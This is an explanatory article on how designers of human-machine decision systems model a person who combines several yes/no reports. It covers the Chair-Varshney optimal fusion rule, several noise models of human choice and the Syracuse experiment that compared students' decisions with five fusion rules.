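# Modelling human judgement as noisy or as an optimal rule in human-machine decision support

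## What an optimal rule is, and how a person can depart from it

In many systems that combine people and machines, a person has to turn several yes/no reports about the same question into one answer. Engineers call this task decision fusion. For example, a doctor may have to decide whether a scan shows a tumour when a diagnostic program has reported yes, two colleagues have reported no, and all three are sometimes wrong. *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (Chen, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) surveys the wider field of people and machines working towards a shared objective, with examples that include surveillance, target recognition and medical diagnosis.

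The doctor's answer often goes on to a later stage, such as a committee or a program that combines it with other doctors' answers. Whoever designs that stage has to decide how much weight to give her answer, which depends on how she reached it. In *Experiments and Models for Decision Fusion by Humans in Inference Networks*, Vempaty, Varshney and colleagues (2017) say one reason to model people is that a designer who knows how a population combines reports can improve the decisions made downstream. The simplest model assumes that the person applies the best available rule, so a designer who uses it first needs to know what that rule is.

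### The Chair-Varshney rule

Two numbers describe how far to trust a source. Its hit rate is the probability that it reports yes when the true answer is yes, and its false-alarm rate is the probability that it reports yes when the true answer is no. The hit rate alone doesn't show how far to trust a source, since a source that always reports yes has a hit rate of 100% but carries no information. The question itself has a prior probability, which is how likely the true answer is to be yes before any reports come in.

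A report is evidence to the extent that it is more likely under one true answer than under the other. If a source has a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, a yes from it is nine times as likely when the true answer is yes as when it is no. The likelihood ratio of that report is nine, and its log-likelihood ratio is the natural logarithm of nine, about 2.20. Logarithms are convenient because the likelihood ratios of independent pieces of evidence multiply, so their logarithms add.

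Chair and Varshney (1986), in *Optimal Data Fusion in Multiple Sensor Detection Systems*, took a set of detectors as given and worked out the best way to combine their decisions. Write p for the prior probability of yes, and h and f for each source's hit rate and false-alarm rate. The Chair-Varshney rule is then to answer yes if

ln[p / (1 − p)] + Σ ln[h / f] + Σ ln[(1 − h) / (1 − f)] > 0

where the first sum runs over the sources that reported yes and the second over those that reported no. For any source better than chance, a yes adds to the total and a no subtracts from it. The zero on the right-hand side assumes that a missed yes costs as much as a false alarm.

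A source's yes and no can carry different weights. Suppose a screening test catches 95% of tumours but also raises an alarm in half of healthy patients. A yes from this test has a weight of only 0.64, because false alarms are so common. A no has a weight of 2.30, more than a no from the 90% source above, even though the test is right only 72.5% of the time when tumours and healthy scans are equally common.

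The prior counts as one more vote. If one scan in five shows a tumour, the total starts at −1.39, and a single vote for "tumour" from the 90% accurate source is enough to make it positive.

When the prior is even and a source errs equally often in both directions, the source's weight depends only on its accuracy, a. The weight is ln[a / (1 − a)], the log-odds that the source is correct. *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (Berend and Kontorovich, 2013) traces this version to Nitzan and Paroush's 1982 work on expert voting and notes that statisticians also know it as naive Bayes. *Online Mixture of Experts* (2025) restates the same weights for combining experts on yes/no questions.

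### A worked example

Suppose the prior is even and the errors are symmetric. One source is right 90% of the time, so its weight is ln(0.9/0.1), or 2.20. The others are each right 70% of the time, so each has a weight of ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85. If the 90% source reports yes and two 70% sources report no, the total is 2.20 − 1.69 = +0.50 and the answer is yes. If a third 70% source also reports no, the total falls to −0.34 and the answer becomes no. Both cases are close, with a 62% chance that the true answer is yes in the first and a 41% chance in the second.

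People may well use something simpler than a sum of logarithms. They might count heads. They might also pick out the source with the best record and go along with it, a shortcut that Vempaty and colleagues take from the literature on human decision making. The rules come apart on quite ordinary votes:

| Votes | Chair-Varshney total | Chair-Varshney rule | Majority vote | Most accurate source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
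| 90% source yes; two 70% sources no | +0.50 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 90% source yes; three 70% sources no | −0.34 | No | No | Yes |
| 90% source and one 70% source yes; two 70% sources no | +1.35 | Yes | Tie | Yes |

When one source is right 90% of the time and two others are each right 70% of the time, the Chair-Varshney rule and "follow the most accurate source" give the same answer on every vote, because the two weaker sources together cannot outweigh the strong one. Both rules are right 90% of the time, compared with 86.8% for majority vote. An experiment with these three sources therefore cannot show whether a person is using the Chair-Varshney rule or following the most accurate source.

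With a third 70% source, the Chair-Varshney rule does slightly better than following the best source. It is right 91.0% of the time, compared with 90.0% for the best source, and majority vote falls to 84.7% if half the ties come out right. The optimal rule and the best-source shortcut differ only when all three weaker sources disagree with the strong one, which happens in about 6% of cases.

### What has to hold for the rule to be optimal

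The most demanding condition is that the sources err independently given the truth. Among patients who have a tumour, one colleague's miss must not make another's more likely. *Distributed Detection With Multiple Sensors* (Viswanathan and Varshney, 1997) expresses this condition by setting the joint probability of the observations, given the truth, equal to the product of their individual probabilities. Colleagues who trained in the same department, or who looked at the same blurred image, will often violate this condition.

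If two of the 70% sources in the four-source example copy the third, their three votes contain only one opinion. The formula still counts them as three independent opinions with a combined weight of 2.54, so they outvote the 90% source every time they disagree with it. The supposedly optimal answer is then right only 70% of the time, while a doctor who followed the 90% source alone would be right 90% of the time.

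*Optimal Data Fusion of Correlated Local Decisions in Multiple Sensor Detection Systems* (Kam, Zhu and Gray, 1992) derives the optimal rule for correlated decisions, which reduces to the Chair-Varshney rule when all the correlations are zero. But the rule needs correlation coefficients of every order, for pairs of sources, triples and so on. Twenty sources require more than a million coefficients for each possible truth. No one could give a doctor that many, and few experimenters could estimate them.

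The rule also needs the error rates, and *Adaptive fusion by reinforcement learning for distributed detection systems* notes that these are not always available in practice. Berend and Kontorovich point out that when the rates are estimated from a track record, no single rule is optimal across all the accuracies the sources might really have. For very short track records, they analyse a more cautious weight, the estimated accuracy minus one half. This gives the 90% source a weight of 0.4 and two 70% sources a combined weight of 0.4, so the close call in the worked example becomes a tie. A person who gives the 90% source less weight than the log-odds formula does may have good reason to doubt a record based on only a few cases.

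The weights should also reflect the error rates of the reports as they arrive. *Decision Fusion in Wireless Networks* (Abdelkader, Al-Dweik and colleagues, 2026) shows how to adjust the weights when the channel between source and decision maker sometimes reverses a report. If the channel reverses one in ten reports from the 90% source, that source's effective accuracy drops to 82% and its weight to 1.52. Two 70% sources with error-free channels can then outvote it.

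The costs of errors affect the rule's threshold. *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks* (2025) lists these costs, with the priors and the sources' performance, among the things one must know to apply the rule. If missing a tumour is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold moves from zero to −2.30. A doctor with an even prior and only the 90% source should then answer yes even when that source reports no, because the 10% chance of a tumour, multiplied by ten, outweighs the 90% chance of a false alarm. An experimenter who scores her against a threshold of zero will record her answer as a mistake.

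Even when every condition holds, the rule is optimal only as a way to use the yes/no reports. Abdelkader and colleagues stress that it is not equivalent to a detector that sees the underlying signals. A doctor who has looked at the scan herself, or heard a colleague hesitate, has evidence that the formula leaves out.

### The match value and the causes of a mismatch

Researchers compare a person's decisions with a reference rule, which is a decision rule that is optimal under stated assumptions. They usually measure closeness by the match value, the share of trials on which the person's decision equals the rule's output for the same input. Vempaty, Koop and colleagues defined it this way, with the Chair-Varshney rule as their reference, in *How efficient are we at fusing decisions?*, an early report from the Syracuse research group behind the 2017 paper. The match value measures agreement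 with the rule rather than accuracy, so a person with a high match value can still be wrong on a case where the rule is also wrong.

Suppose a person's match value is 80%. One possible cause of the shortfall is noise, meaning variation in a person's decisions when the relevant input is the same. The doctor may misread a number, lose her place in the list, or find the case so close that she could give either answer. If she saw the same reports next week, she might answer differently.

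She might also apply a different rule with perfect consistency. Someone who always follows the most accurate source will depart from the Chair-Varshney rule whenever enough weaker sources disagree with that source. This is a systematic deviation, meaning a departure from the reference rule that recurs in the same direction whenever the same input recurs. Noise and systematic deviation can occur in the same person.

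The fault may also lie with the reference rule. In the example of the copied votes, the doctor who follows the best source agrees with the formula in only 66% of cases, but she is right far more often than the formula is. The same problem may affect the study by Vempaty and colleagues. Their sources were people who had tried to recall whether a word had appeared on a study list, and people tend to believe they remember emotionally charged words such as "murder" whether or not they studied them. Vempaty and colleagues give this as a reason for using real people's answers instead of invented ones. But it also means that several sources can share the same false memory, in which case their errors are not independent. A participant who discounted a row of yes votes for "murder" would be reasoning well, but her match value would fall.

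Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024) argue in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* that researchers can attribute poor performance to bias only if they gave participants the information a rational agent would need to find the right decision. The paper examines 39 studies that claimed to find biased behaviour in AI-assisted decisions, and only 10 met this standard in at least one condition. The criterion concerns claims of bias, but it applies equally to claims of noise, because a participant who has to guess a missing prior or cost can depart from the reference rule without any randomness.

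The cause of a departure matters to a designer because two people can have the same match value but differ in accuracy. In the example with four independent sources, two doctors could each agree with the Chair-Varshney rule in 94% of cases, one by always following the 90% source and the other by applying the optimal rule but slipping at random in about 6% of cases. The first doctor is right 90% of the time. The second is right only 86% of the time, because she is as likely to slip on an easy case as on a close one. A program that weights their answers by log-odds should give the first doctor a weight of 2.20 and the second 1.83, but it cannot calculate these weights from the match value, which is the same for both.

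A closer look at the same data cannot settle the question either if each case appeared only once. With one answer per case, any list of answers fits some fixed rule, though the rule may have to be a very odd one that treats the mismatched cases as exceptions. The optimal rule with random slips could also produce any list, with some probability. Patterns in the mismatches do help. If they are concentrated in cases where the best source disagrees with all the others, a rule of following the best source becomes the more plausible account. But a researcher can only test the rules she thinks of, and whatever those rules fail to explain will look random.

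The early Syracuse report compared people with the Chair-Varshney rule alone, found that it did not reproduce their decisions, and concluded that human behaviour is not deterministic. It cited earlier work by Payne and Bettman for the claim that the same person may answer differently at different times. Discussions with the psychologists on the team then brought up other rules that people use, and the 2017 paper added some of them to the model. Part of what the first model treated as randomness could now be attributed to a difference in rule. The 2017 paper still describes people as fusing decisions stochastically, and *Human-Machine Inference Networks for Smart Decision Making* (Vempaty, Kailkhura and Varshney, 2018) repeats that people typically use non-deterministic rules.

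The evidence better supports a weaker reading of that claim. If ten doctors each follow a fixed rule of their own, the answer still looks random to a designer who does not know which doctor is on duty. Vempaty and colleagues say that their model aims to reproduce the variability of a population and does not necessarily capture individual choices. That may be enough for a large system, but it does not show whether a particular doctor would change her mind if she saw the same reports again. Someone would have to show her the reports again to find out, and even if her answer stayed the same, that would not show whether her rule or the reference rule suited the task better.

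## Mathematical models of a noisy decision maker

Designers can rarely show a doctor the same reports twice, so they usually start from a formula for how her answers scatter around the reference rule. The common formulas differ in whether randomness enters when she gives her answer, when she weighs the case for yes against the case for no, when she takes in each report, or while the evidence builds up over time. They therefore lead to different predictions about which cases she will get wrong and what happens when she has more sources to combine.

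Most of these models use the Chair-Varshney total, written L below. Its sign gives the rule's answer, and its size, |L|, gives the strength of the evidence. L is the log-odds that the true answer is yes, so the rule is right 62% of the time when |L| is 0.5 and 95% of the time when |L| is 3.

### Flips and logit choices

In the flip model, the person works out the rule's answer, v, and then either gives it or reverses it:

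answer = v with probability p, and the opposite of v with probability 1 − p

Here p is the decision maker's match value. Vempaty and colleagues, who built their account of decision fusion on this model, attribute the randomness to uncertainty in how people perceive and encode what they see. For simplicity, they added noise to the final decision instead of modelling that process. In their version, each person has a fixed rule, which may or may not be optimal, and a fixed match value. Both vary from person to person.

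The logit choice model puts the randomness in the comparison between yes and no:

P(yes) = 1 / (1 + e^(−βL))

The slope β sets how sensitive the person is to the evidence. When β is zero she guesses, and as β grows she gets closer to always following the rule. Her chance of agreeing with the rule is 1 / (1 + e^(−β|L|)), which rises with the strength of the evidence, |L|.

Suppose one doctor flips with a match value of 0.83, about the average that Vempaty and colleagues measured for people combining five or more sources. She departs from the rule 17% of the time, however clear the case is. Another doctor makes logit choices with a slope of 1, so she agrees with the rule in 62% of cases when |L| is 0.5, 73% when it is 1 and 95% when it is 3. The logit doctor is less reliable than the flipping doctor on close cases, where |L| is below 1.59, and more reliable on clearer ones.

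The logit doctor's slips also do less damage, because she makes most of them when |L| is small, while the flipping doctor spreads hers evenly. When |L| is 0.5, the rule itself is wrong 38% of the time, so an answer that departs from it still has a 38% chance of being right. When |L| is 3, that chance is only 5%.

Under the flip model, if a person's match value is 0.83 and each flip is independent, she will give two different answers to the same case 28% of the time, whether the case is close or obvious. *Noise in Cognition* (Sanborn, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reviews experiments in which people chose between gambles. They reversed about 25% of their choices when the options had similar expected values, but were inconsistent in only 2% to 6% of choices when one option was at least as good as the other on every count. No single flip rate fits both figures, which suggests that a constant flip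 rate is a poor description of how one person varies. The comparison is indirect, because these people were stating preferences about money rather than combining reports.

Constant errors may still have a place alongside the logit curve. People sometimes press the wrong key or lose concentration, and they can do that on easy cases too. A model can allow for this with a lapse rate, ε, the share of cases on which the person guesses:

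P(agree) = (1 − ε) / (1 + e^(−β|L|)) + ε/2

With a lapse rate of 4%, even the clearest case produces agreement only 98% of the time. If the analyst leaves lapses out of the model, a few careless answers to easy cases can lower the fitted slope and make the person look noisier on every case.

With a slope of 1, a person says yes exactly as often as yes is true for evidence of that strength, which psychologists call probability matching. *On the Origins of Suboptimality in Human Probabilistic Inference* (Acerbi, Vijayakumar and Wolpert, 2014) tested a version of this idea with 24 participants, who had to locate a hidden target using a displayed set of possible positions and an imprecise cue. The study compared many combinations of noise and decision strategy, and rejected probability matching. The best model included noise in the participants' reading of the displayed positions, a noisy final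 judgement and occasional lapses. A slope of 1 is convenient for a worked example, but a designer should therefore estimate the slope from data.

### Noise in every report

A doctor with 20 reports in front of her has more chances to misread a number or lose track of her running total than a doctor with two. The noisy-inference model captures this by adding a separate error to each item. If w_i is the correct signed weight of report i and e_i is her error on it, her total is

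L̂ = Σ (w_i + e_i)

and she answers according to its sign. When the errors are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation s, their variances add up. The total error after n reports has a standard deviation of s√n, and the chance that she agrees with the rule is

P(agree) = Φ(|L| / (s√n))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

In *Computational Precision of Mental Inference as Critical Source of Human Choice Suboptimality*, Drugowitsch, Wyart and colleagues (2016) tested where noise enters a decision. Participants watched a sequence of 2 to 16 tilted patterns ("cards") at about three a second, then judged which of two or three decks the cards came from. The variance in their choices grew almost linearly with the number of cards, as expected if each card adds its own error. Noise at the moment of choosing would have been the same size after 2 cards as after 16. A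 model that put the errors in adding up the evidence fitted the data somewhat better than one that put them in interpreting each card.

The noisy-inference model also predicts that agreement will fall when extra reports cancel each other out, because L stays the same while the error grows. *An Accumulation-of-Evidence Task Using Visual Pulses for Mice Navigating in Virtual Reality* reports this pattern in mice, which passed towers on their left and right and had to judge which side had more. For a given difference between the two sides, they did worse as the total number of towers rose, while the time they spent among the towers made no detectable difference. This favours an error for each item over a memory that fades with time, at least in mice.

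Noise of this kind can also produce errors that lean in one direction. Herce Castañón, Moran and colleagues (2019), in *Human noise blindness drives suboptimal cognitive inference*, argue that people allow for noise in what they see but are blind to the noise they add when they integrate discordant information. For example, a doctor might add up the evidence from several reports on each scan, in a clinic where one scan in five shows a tumour. If she knew that her addition was unreliable, she would demand stronger reports before overriding the low prior. If she trusts her total completely, she will say "tumour" too often, and her average judgement will deviate systematically even though her individual slips are random.

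### Evidence that accumulates over time

Drift-diffusion models describe a decision as it unfolds. The person's evidence, x, starts near zero and moves according to

dx = μ dt + σ dW

The drift μ is the average rate at which evidence builds up for the correct answer, and the term σ dW adds random fluctuations. A prior that favours one answer moves the starting point towards that answer. *Mixed Human-Robot Team Surveillance* (Srivastava, Surana and colleagues, 2013) uses the model for an operator who examines images from a drone, and distinguishes between an operator who takes her own time and one who must answer by a deadline.

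An operator who takes her own time answers when x reaches a threshold, +a for one answer or −a for the other. With an even prior, she picks the correct side with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−2aμ/σ²))

This is the logit formula again, with the drift in place of the strength of evidence. Stewart, Cao and colleagues (2011), in *Towards Human–Robot Teams*, cite this link as one reason to use logit choices to model people in mixed teams. They also note that drift-diffusion is the continuous limit of the sequential probability ratio test, a statistical procedure that gathers evidence until the likelihood ratio is large enough. The person in this model therefore follows a sensible stopping rule, and her errors come from the evidence that reaches her.

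The drift-diffusion model also predicts response times. With σ and a both equal to 1, a difficult case with a drift of 0.5 gives the right answer 73% of the time after an average of 0.92 time units. A clear case with a drift of 1.5 gives the right answer 95% of the time after an average of 0.60 units. A logit model could produce the same two percentages, but it does not predict response times. *Performance of M-ary soft fusion systems using simulated human responses* (Bucci, Acharya and Kam, 2014) proposes using drift-diffusion models in place of people when engineers compare fusion designs, because the models generate decisions, confidence ratings and response times without the burden of human testing. The reliability of such a comparison depends on how closely the simulated responses match those of real people.

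At a deadline T, the operator answers according to the sign of x. If both answers are equally likely beforehand, her accuracy is Φ(μ√T/σ), so quadrupling T doubles μ√T/σ.

### The confusion matrix

A confusion matrix records only how often a person gives each answer for each true state. For yes/no questions, it holds two independent numbers, the person's hit rate and false-alarm rate. For three possible diagnoses, it has nine entries, six of them independent. The matrix doesn't include a rule to compare the person's answers against, and it doesn't show whether the errors are random.

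Dawid and Skene showed in 1979 how to estimate these matrices for clinicians even when nobody knows the patients' true conditions. Their method starts with a guess at each patient's condition, such as the majority answer. It uses those guesses to estimate each clinician's error rates, uses the error rates to improve the guesses, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing much. Like the Chair-Varshney rule, the method assumes that errors are independent, which is often untrue of two doctors who have read the same four reports.

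Every other model implies some confusion matrix. For the flip model, if the underlying rule has hit rate h and the person's match value is p, Vempaty and colleagues derive her hit rate as

ph + (1 − p)(1 − h)

and the same formula converts the false-alarm rate. In the earlier example with one 90% source and three 70% sources, the Chair-Varshney rule is right 91% of the time. A doctor who applies it with a match value of 0.83 is right 77% of the time, and a program that combines her answer with others should give it a weight of 1.21 instead of 2.31. The matrix supplies that weight directly from her record. It can also represent a doctor who raises too many false alarms but misses few tumours, whereas random flips lower both kinds of accuracy together when the rule's errors are symmetric.

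However, a matrix measured on one mix of cases may be inaccurate for another. If a hospital sends the logit doctor only the difficult scans, both her error rates will rise, and the designer could not have predicted this from the matrix.

### What happens as sources are added

Suppose the prior is even and every source is independent and right 70% of the time. With more sources, the true answer tends to lead by more votes, and the typical |L| increases. The table gives the average share of cases in which each kind of person agrees with the Chair-Varshney rule. The flip model has a match value of 0.83, and the logit model has a slope of 1. The noisy-inference model has an error of 0.76 per report, which makes it match the logit model at five sources.

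| Number of sources | Flip model | Logit choice model | Noisy inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 83% | 84% | 84% |
| 11 | 83% | 92% | 88% |
| 21 | 83% | 97% | 93% |

Agreement in the flip model stays constant because the probability of a flip does not depend on the evidence. In the logit model, the noise stays the same size while the evidence grows, so agreement rises quickly. Agreement rises more slowly in the noisy-inference model because, as Drugowitsch and colleagues explain, the signal grows in proportion to n while the standard deviation of the noise grows in proportion to √n.

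Under the flip model, a person who reverses 17% of her answers can be right at most 83% of the time, so a hospital that bought her more sources would soon be wasting its money. Under the logit and noisy-inference models, more good sources keep improving her accuracy.

The averages depend on the new sources being informative. L is 0.85 in favour of the majority whether 5 sources split three to two or 21 sources split eleven to ten. The flip model predicts 83% agreement in both cases and the logit model predicts 70%, but the noisy-inference model predicts 69% with 5 sources and 60% with 21. Including large, almost evenly divided panels as well as small ones would therefore help a researcher tell noisy inference from logit choice.

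So far each person has had as much time and attention as she needs. None of the three formulas in the table includes task load, which is different from the number of sources. To represent overload, a designer has to let a parameter change with load. The match value could fall, the logit slope could flatten, or the error on each report could grow. Suppose the noisy-inference doctor has to hurry through 21 reports and her error on each one doubles. Her agreement with the rule then falls from 93% to 82%, slightly below her agreement with five reports at her own pace. Agreement that rises with the first few sources and later falls may therefore be a sign of overload.

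Drift-diffusion handles task load more naturally because it already includes time. Suppose an operator is right 97.7% of the time when she has four minutes for each image. If the images arrive four times as fast, leaving her one minute each, her accuracy drops to 84.1%, and with 15 seconds each it drops to 69.1%. Srivastava and colleagues use this kind of curve of accuracy against time to decide how long an operator should spend on one task while others lose value in the queue. The calculation assumes that hurrying only shortens the time she spends accumulating evidence, and that she doesn't also become tired or flustered.

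Overload can also change the decision rule itself. Vempaty and colleagues considered the possibility that people facing many sources use a censored version of the Chair-Varshney rule, which ignores every report whose weight falls below a threshold. People's answers would then agree less with the full rule even if they became no noisier. However, Sanborn and colleagues report that people's responses become more unpredictable under cognitive load, which suggests some added noise.

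### Pilots and the remnant

Engineers had met the same difficulty with aircraft pilots in the 1960s, when Duane McRuer and his colleagues wanted to predict how a pilot would move the controls in response to an error on a display. They described the pilot as a linear control rule with a delay, plus a "remnant", the part of the control movements that the linear rule could not explain.

Experimenters could measure the remnant by moving the display according to a sum of a few sine waves. A fixed linear rule responds only at the frequencies of those waves, so control movement at any other frequency belongs to the remnant. Some of this movement may be noise, but a pilot who consistently reacts only to large errors also produces it, because his rule isn't linear. The remnant can therefore include the effects of a perfectly repeatable habit, as can the gap between a doctor's match value and 100%.

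Kleinman, Baron and Levison replaced the fitted control rule with an optimal one in 1970. The pilot in their model sees the display late and through noise, and his hand movements are noisy too. He makes the best use of the information he has to keep his errors and control effort as small as he can. The standard of comparison therefore now includes the pilot's own limits. The size of the noise still has to come from measurements.

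### Rational inattention

Rational inattention treats the amount of noise as something the person chooses. *A maximum entropy model of bounded rational decision-making with prior beliefs* (2021) recounts that Christopher Sims brought the idea into macroeconomics in 2003, starting from the premise that people have a limited capacity to process information. Matějka and McKay extended it in 2015 to choices between separate options. In their 2018 overview of human-machine networks, Vempaty and colleagues suggested that rational inattention could help build a theory of individual decisions.

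The person first decides how much to find out, then chooses based on what she has learned. Information improves her choice, but she has to give up some payoff to get it, and *Estimating a Rational Inattention Discrete Choice Model* (2026) defines λ as the amount she gives up per unit. The usual measure of information is mutual information, the average amount by which a signal reduces her uncertainty. *Identification and Estimation of A Rational Inattention Discrete Choice Model* (2020) interprets this as the number of yes/no questions she has to ask. If λ is zero, she learns which option is better and always takes it. If λ is positive, she stops while some uncertainty remains, so her choices vary even though she is doing as well as she can.

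With this measure of cost, the probability that she chooses option i in a given case is

P(i) = b_i e^(v_i/λ) / Σ_j b_j e^(v_j/λ)

where v_i is the payoff from option i in that case and b_i is how often she chooses it across all cases. *Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention* (2017) points out that this is a logit model in which the logarithm of b_i shifts the payoffs. The shift reflects the habits she has formed from knowing what is usually best.

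Suppose a right answer is worth one unit to the doctor and a wrong one is worth nothing. If tumours and healthy scans are equally common and λ is 0.5, she answers correctly 88% of the time. If the reward doubles, she attends more closely and her accuracy rises to 98%. In a flip model with a fixed match value, her accuracy would not change.

The prior has a large effect. If one scan in five shows a tumour and λ is still 0.5, she reports only 47% of the tumours and raises false alarms on 1.6% of the healthy scans. With the same prior and λ above 0.72, her best strategy is to look at nothing and always answer "healthy", which makes her right 80% of the time. Her behaviour then contains no randomness. *Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention* notes that, in general, the model can give some options zero probability, so that the person considers only the others.

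Under rational inattention, this doctor departs from the Chair-Varshney rule because the rule ignores the cost of attention. This may be true, but an analyst can often find some cost of information that makes a single set of choices look optimal. The theory becomes testable when the experimenter changes the stakes or the prior and the same cost has to explain both sets of choices.

*Rational Inattention and Perceptual Distance* (2019) reports the criticism that the usual measure of cost lacks "perceptual distance", meaning that it ignores how similar two states are. If the probabilities and payoffs are the same, the measure assigns the same cost to telling 50 dots from 51 as to telling 50 from 100, although people find the first task much harder. It is therefore more plausible for a doctor deciding which records to open than for one examining a blurred image.

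### The data each model needs

Every model needs the person's answers, and all except the confusion matrix also need a measure of the evidence or payoffs in each case. What other data a model needs depends on which part of the decision it treats as random.

| Model | Where randomness enters | Most useful data |
|---|---|---|
| Flip | Final answer | The rule's output for each case |
| Logit choice | Comparison of yes and no | Cases with weak and strong evidence |
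| Noisy inference | Each item of evidence | Different numbers of items at the same total strength |
| Drift-diffusion | Evidence as it builds up | Response times, or several deadlines |
| Confusion matrix | Not specified | True answers, or several people's answers to the same cases |
| Rational inattention | What the person chooses to learn | Several levels of reward and several priors |

Choices alone can distinguish the flip model from the logit model if the cases vary enough. At |L| = 3, the two doctors described above agree with the rule 83% and 95% of the time, and a hundred answers to such cases would usually be enough to tell which doctor gave them.

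The exact shape of the noise is much harder to recover. If a person adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1.7 to L, she agrees with the rule in 62%, 72% and 96% of cases at strengths of 0.5, 1 and 3. The logit model gives 62%, 73% and 95%. Telling the two apart would take thousands of answers, and the difference hardly matters to a designer. Sanborn and colleagues recommend asking people for numerical estimates instead, because yes/no answers contain little information about the distribution.

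Noisy inference and logit choice look alike if every case has the same number of items, because s√n is then constant. Drugowitsch and colleagues criticise earlier studies of learning and reasoning on these grounds. Even with a varying number of cards, they needed a further experiment to measure noise in people's vision directly. On some trials they asked only about the tilt of the last card, and participants could distinguish tilts that differed by about 2.4 degrees. Visual noise would have had to blur the tilts by about 21 degrees to explain the errors on the full task.

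Choices alone may not distinguish drift-diffusion from rational inattention, even in principle. *Identification in discrete choice models with imperfect information* (2019) describes proofs by Hébert and Woodford and by Morris and Strack that some models of accumulating evidence give the same choice probabilities as rational inattention with a suitable information cost. Response times could help separate them. With three or more options, choices can at least distinguish rational inattention from an ordinary logit model. In an ordinary logit model, adding an option leaves the relative odds of the existing ones unchanged, but *Identification and Estimation of A Rational Inattention Discrete Choice Model* explains that rational inattention does not require this.

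None of these comparisons is reliable if the analyst has assumed the wrong rule, so *Imperfect Bayesian inference in visual perception* recommends fitting each candidate rule both with and without noise. Even then, a rule that depends on something the analyst failed to record will look like noise. Prat-Carrabin, Meyniel and colleagues (2021), in *Biases and Variability from Costly Bayesian Inference*, give an example in which a person estimates how often a coin lands heads, and holding a precise belief takes mental effort. The best compromise between accuracy and effort makes her gradually forget earlier flips. If forgetting halves the weight of the evidence at each step, she estimates a 40% chance of heads after two heads followed by two tails, but 60% after two tails followed by two heads. An analyst who recorded only the totals, and not the order, would see the same input produce different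 answers, although the person's rule contains no randomness.

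## The decision-fusion experiment: people compared with the optimal rule

The main evidence for applying the flip model to decision fusion comes from one experiment at Syracuse University, in which students judged words based on other students' answers. In 2014, Vempaty and colleagues reported on the first 21 participants, comparing them only with the Chair-Varshney rule. In *Decision fusion by people* (2015), Vempaty, Varshney and colleagues used the results to build a model with separate levels for individuals, crowds and populations. The 2017 paper reported on 60 participants in total and compared them with four more rules.

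### Two groups of students

In the first stage, 45 psychology students studied a list of 100 English words. They then saw 200 words one at a time, the 100 from the list and 100 new ones, and had six seconds to say whether each was on the list. These students became the sources for the second stage.

Another 60 students then tried to work out which words were on the list. On each trial, a participant saw a word, such as "Project", and the answers that 2, 5, 10 or 20 of the sources had given for it. Each answer appeared with the source's accuracy over the whole test and her yes-rate, the share of all the words to which she said yes. The participant pressed a key for yes or no, then rated her confidence from 1 to 3. Both groups took part for course credit, and the papers mention no reward for accuracy.

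Vempaty and colleagues collected real votes in the first stage because they thought participants would probably distrust invented ones, perhaps without realising it. Some words are easier to remember than others, and random votes would not reflect this. For example, people tend to be very accurate about uncommon words such as "ire".

### From accuracy to error rates

The Chair-Varshney rule needs each source's hit rate and false-alarm rate, but participants saw accuracy and yes-rate. Half the test words came from the list, so a source's accuracy, a, is the average of her hit rate h and 1 − f, where f is her false-alarm rate. Her yes-rate, b, is the average of h and f. Solving for the two error rates gives

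h = a + b − 1/2

f = b − a + 1/2

A source with an accuracy of 0.8 and a yes-rate of 0.6 therefore has a hit rate of 0.9 and a false-alarm rate of 0.3. Because she says yes more often than no, her yes has a weight of only ln(0.9/0.3), or 1.10, while her no has a weight of ln(0.7/0.1), or 1.95. A participant who looked only at her accuracy would give both answers a weight of 1.39.

With 20 sources on the screen, someone applying the rule exactly would have to do this 20 times, take 20 logarithms and add them up. Very likely none of the students did. Those whose answers closely matched the rule's were probably doing something simpler that usually leads to the same answer.

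The conversion also requires knowing that half the words came from the list, and the 2017 paper does not mention telling participants this. The early report, however, describes the numbers on the screen as false-positive and false-negative rates, and if participants saw those, they had nothing to convert.

### Five rules and their match values

Vempaty and colleagues compared the participants' answers with five rules. The first two were the Chair-Varshney rule and majority vote. The third followed the most accurate source. The fourth, which they called the most reliable decision, followed the single report with the largest Chair-Varshney weight. The fifth was the censored rule, with the threshold set at a weight of 0.9.

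The most accurate source's answer can differ from the most reliable report. Suppose the source with an accuracy of 0.8 and a yes-rate of 0.6 says yes, while a second source, with an accuracy of 0.75 and a yes-rate of 0.65, says no. The first source is more accurate, but her yes has a weight of only 1.10. The second source rarely says no to a word from the list, so her no has a weight of 1.79. The most reliable report is therefore "no", and the Chair-Varshney rule also gives "no".

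The table gives the average match value for each rule across the 60 participants, with the standard deviation between participants.

| Rule | 2 sources | 5 sources | 10 sources | 20 sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chair-Varshney rule | 0.80 ± 0.17 | 0.83 ± 0.18 | 0.83 ± 0.18 | 0.83 ± 0.18 |
| Most accurate source | 0.81 ± 0.18 | 0.76 ± 0.14 | 0.75 ± 0.14 | 0.73 ± 0.13 |
| Most reliable report | 0.80 ± 0.17 | 0.75 ± 0.14 | 0.74 ± 0.14 | 0.73 ± 0.13 |
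| Censored rule | 0.57 ± 0.12 | 0.75 ± 0.18 | 0.79 ± 0.17 | 0.82 ± 0.17 |
| Majority vote | 0.47 ± 0.09 | 0.46 ± 0.10 | 0.46 ± 0.09 | 0.45 ± 0.09 |

With five or more sources, people's decisions were closest on average to the Chair-Varshney rule. The two shortcuts also have high match values, but this doesn't mean that anyone used them. Suppose every participant applied the Chair-Varshney rule but randomly flipped some decisions, and the rule agreed with the most accurate source on 89% of five-source trials. Participants would then match the most accurate source 76% of the time, as in the table, without trying to follow it.

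Vempaty and colleagues observe that people's agreement with the Chair-Varshney rule and its censored version improves as sources are added. For the full rule, agreement rises by three percentage points between two sources and five, and does not improve after that. Each average has a standard error of about 0.02, so the three-point rise could easily be chance, although comparing each person's own results across different numbers of sources would be a more sensitive test.

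The improvement looked larger in the early report. The curves that Vempaty and colleagues fitted to the first 21 participants average 0.82 with two sources and 0.88 with 20. If the later sample of 60 participants includes those 21, the average for the other 39 must have risen from about 0.79 to about 0.80.

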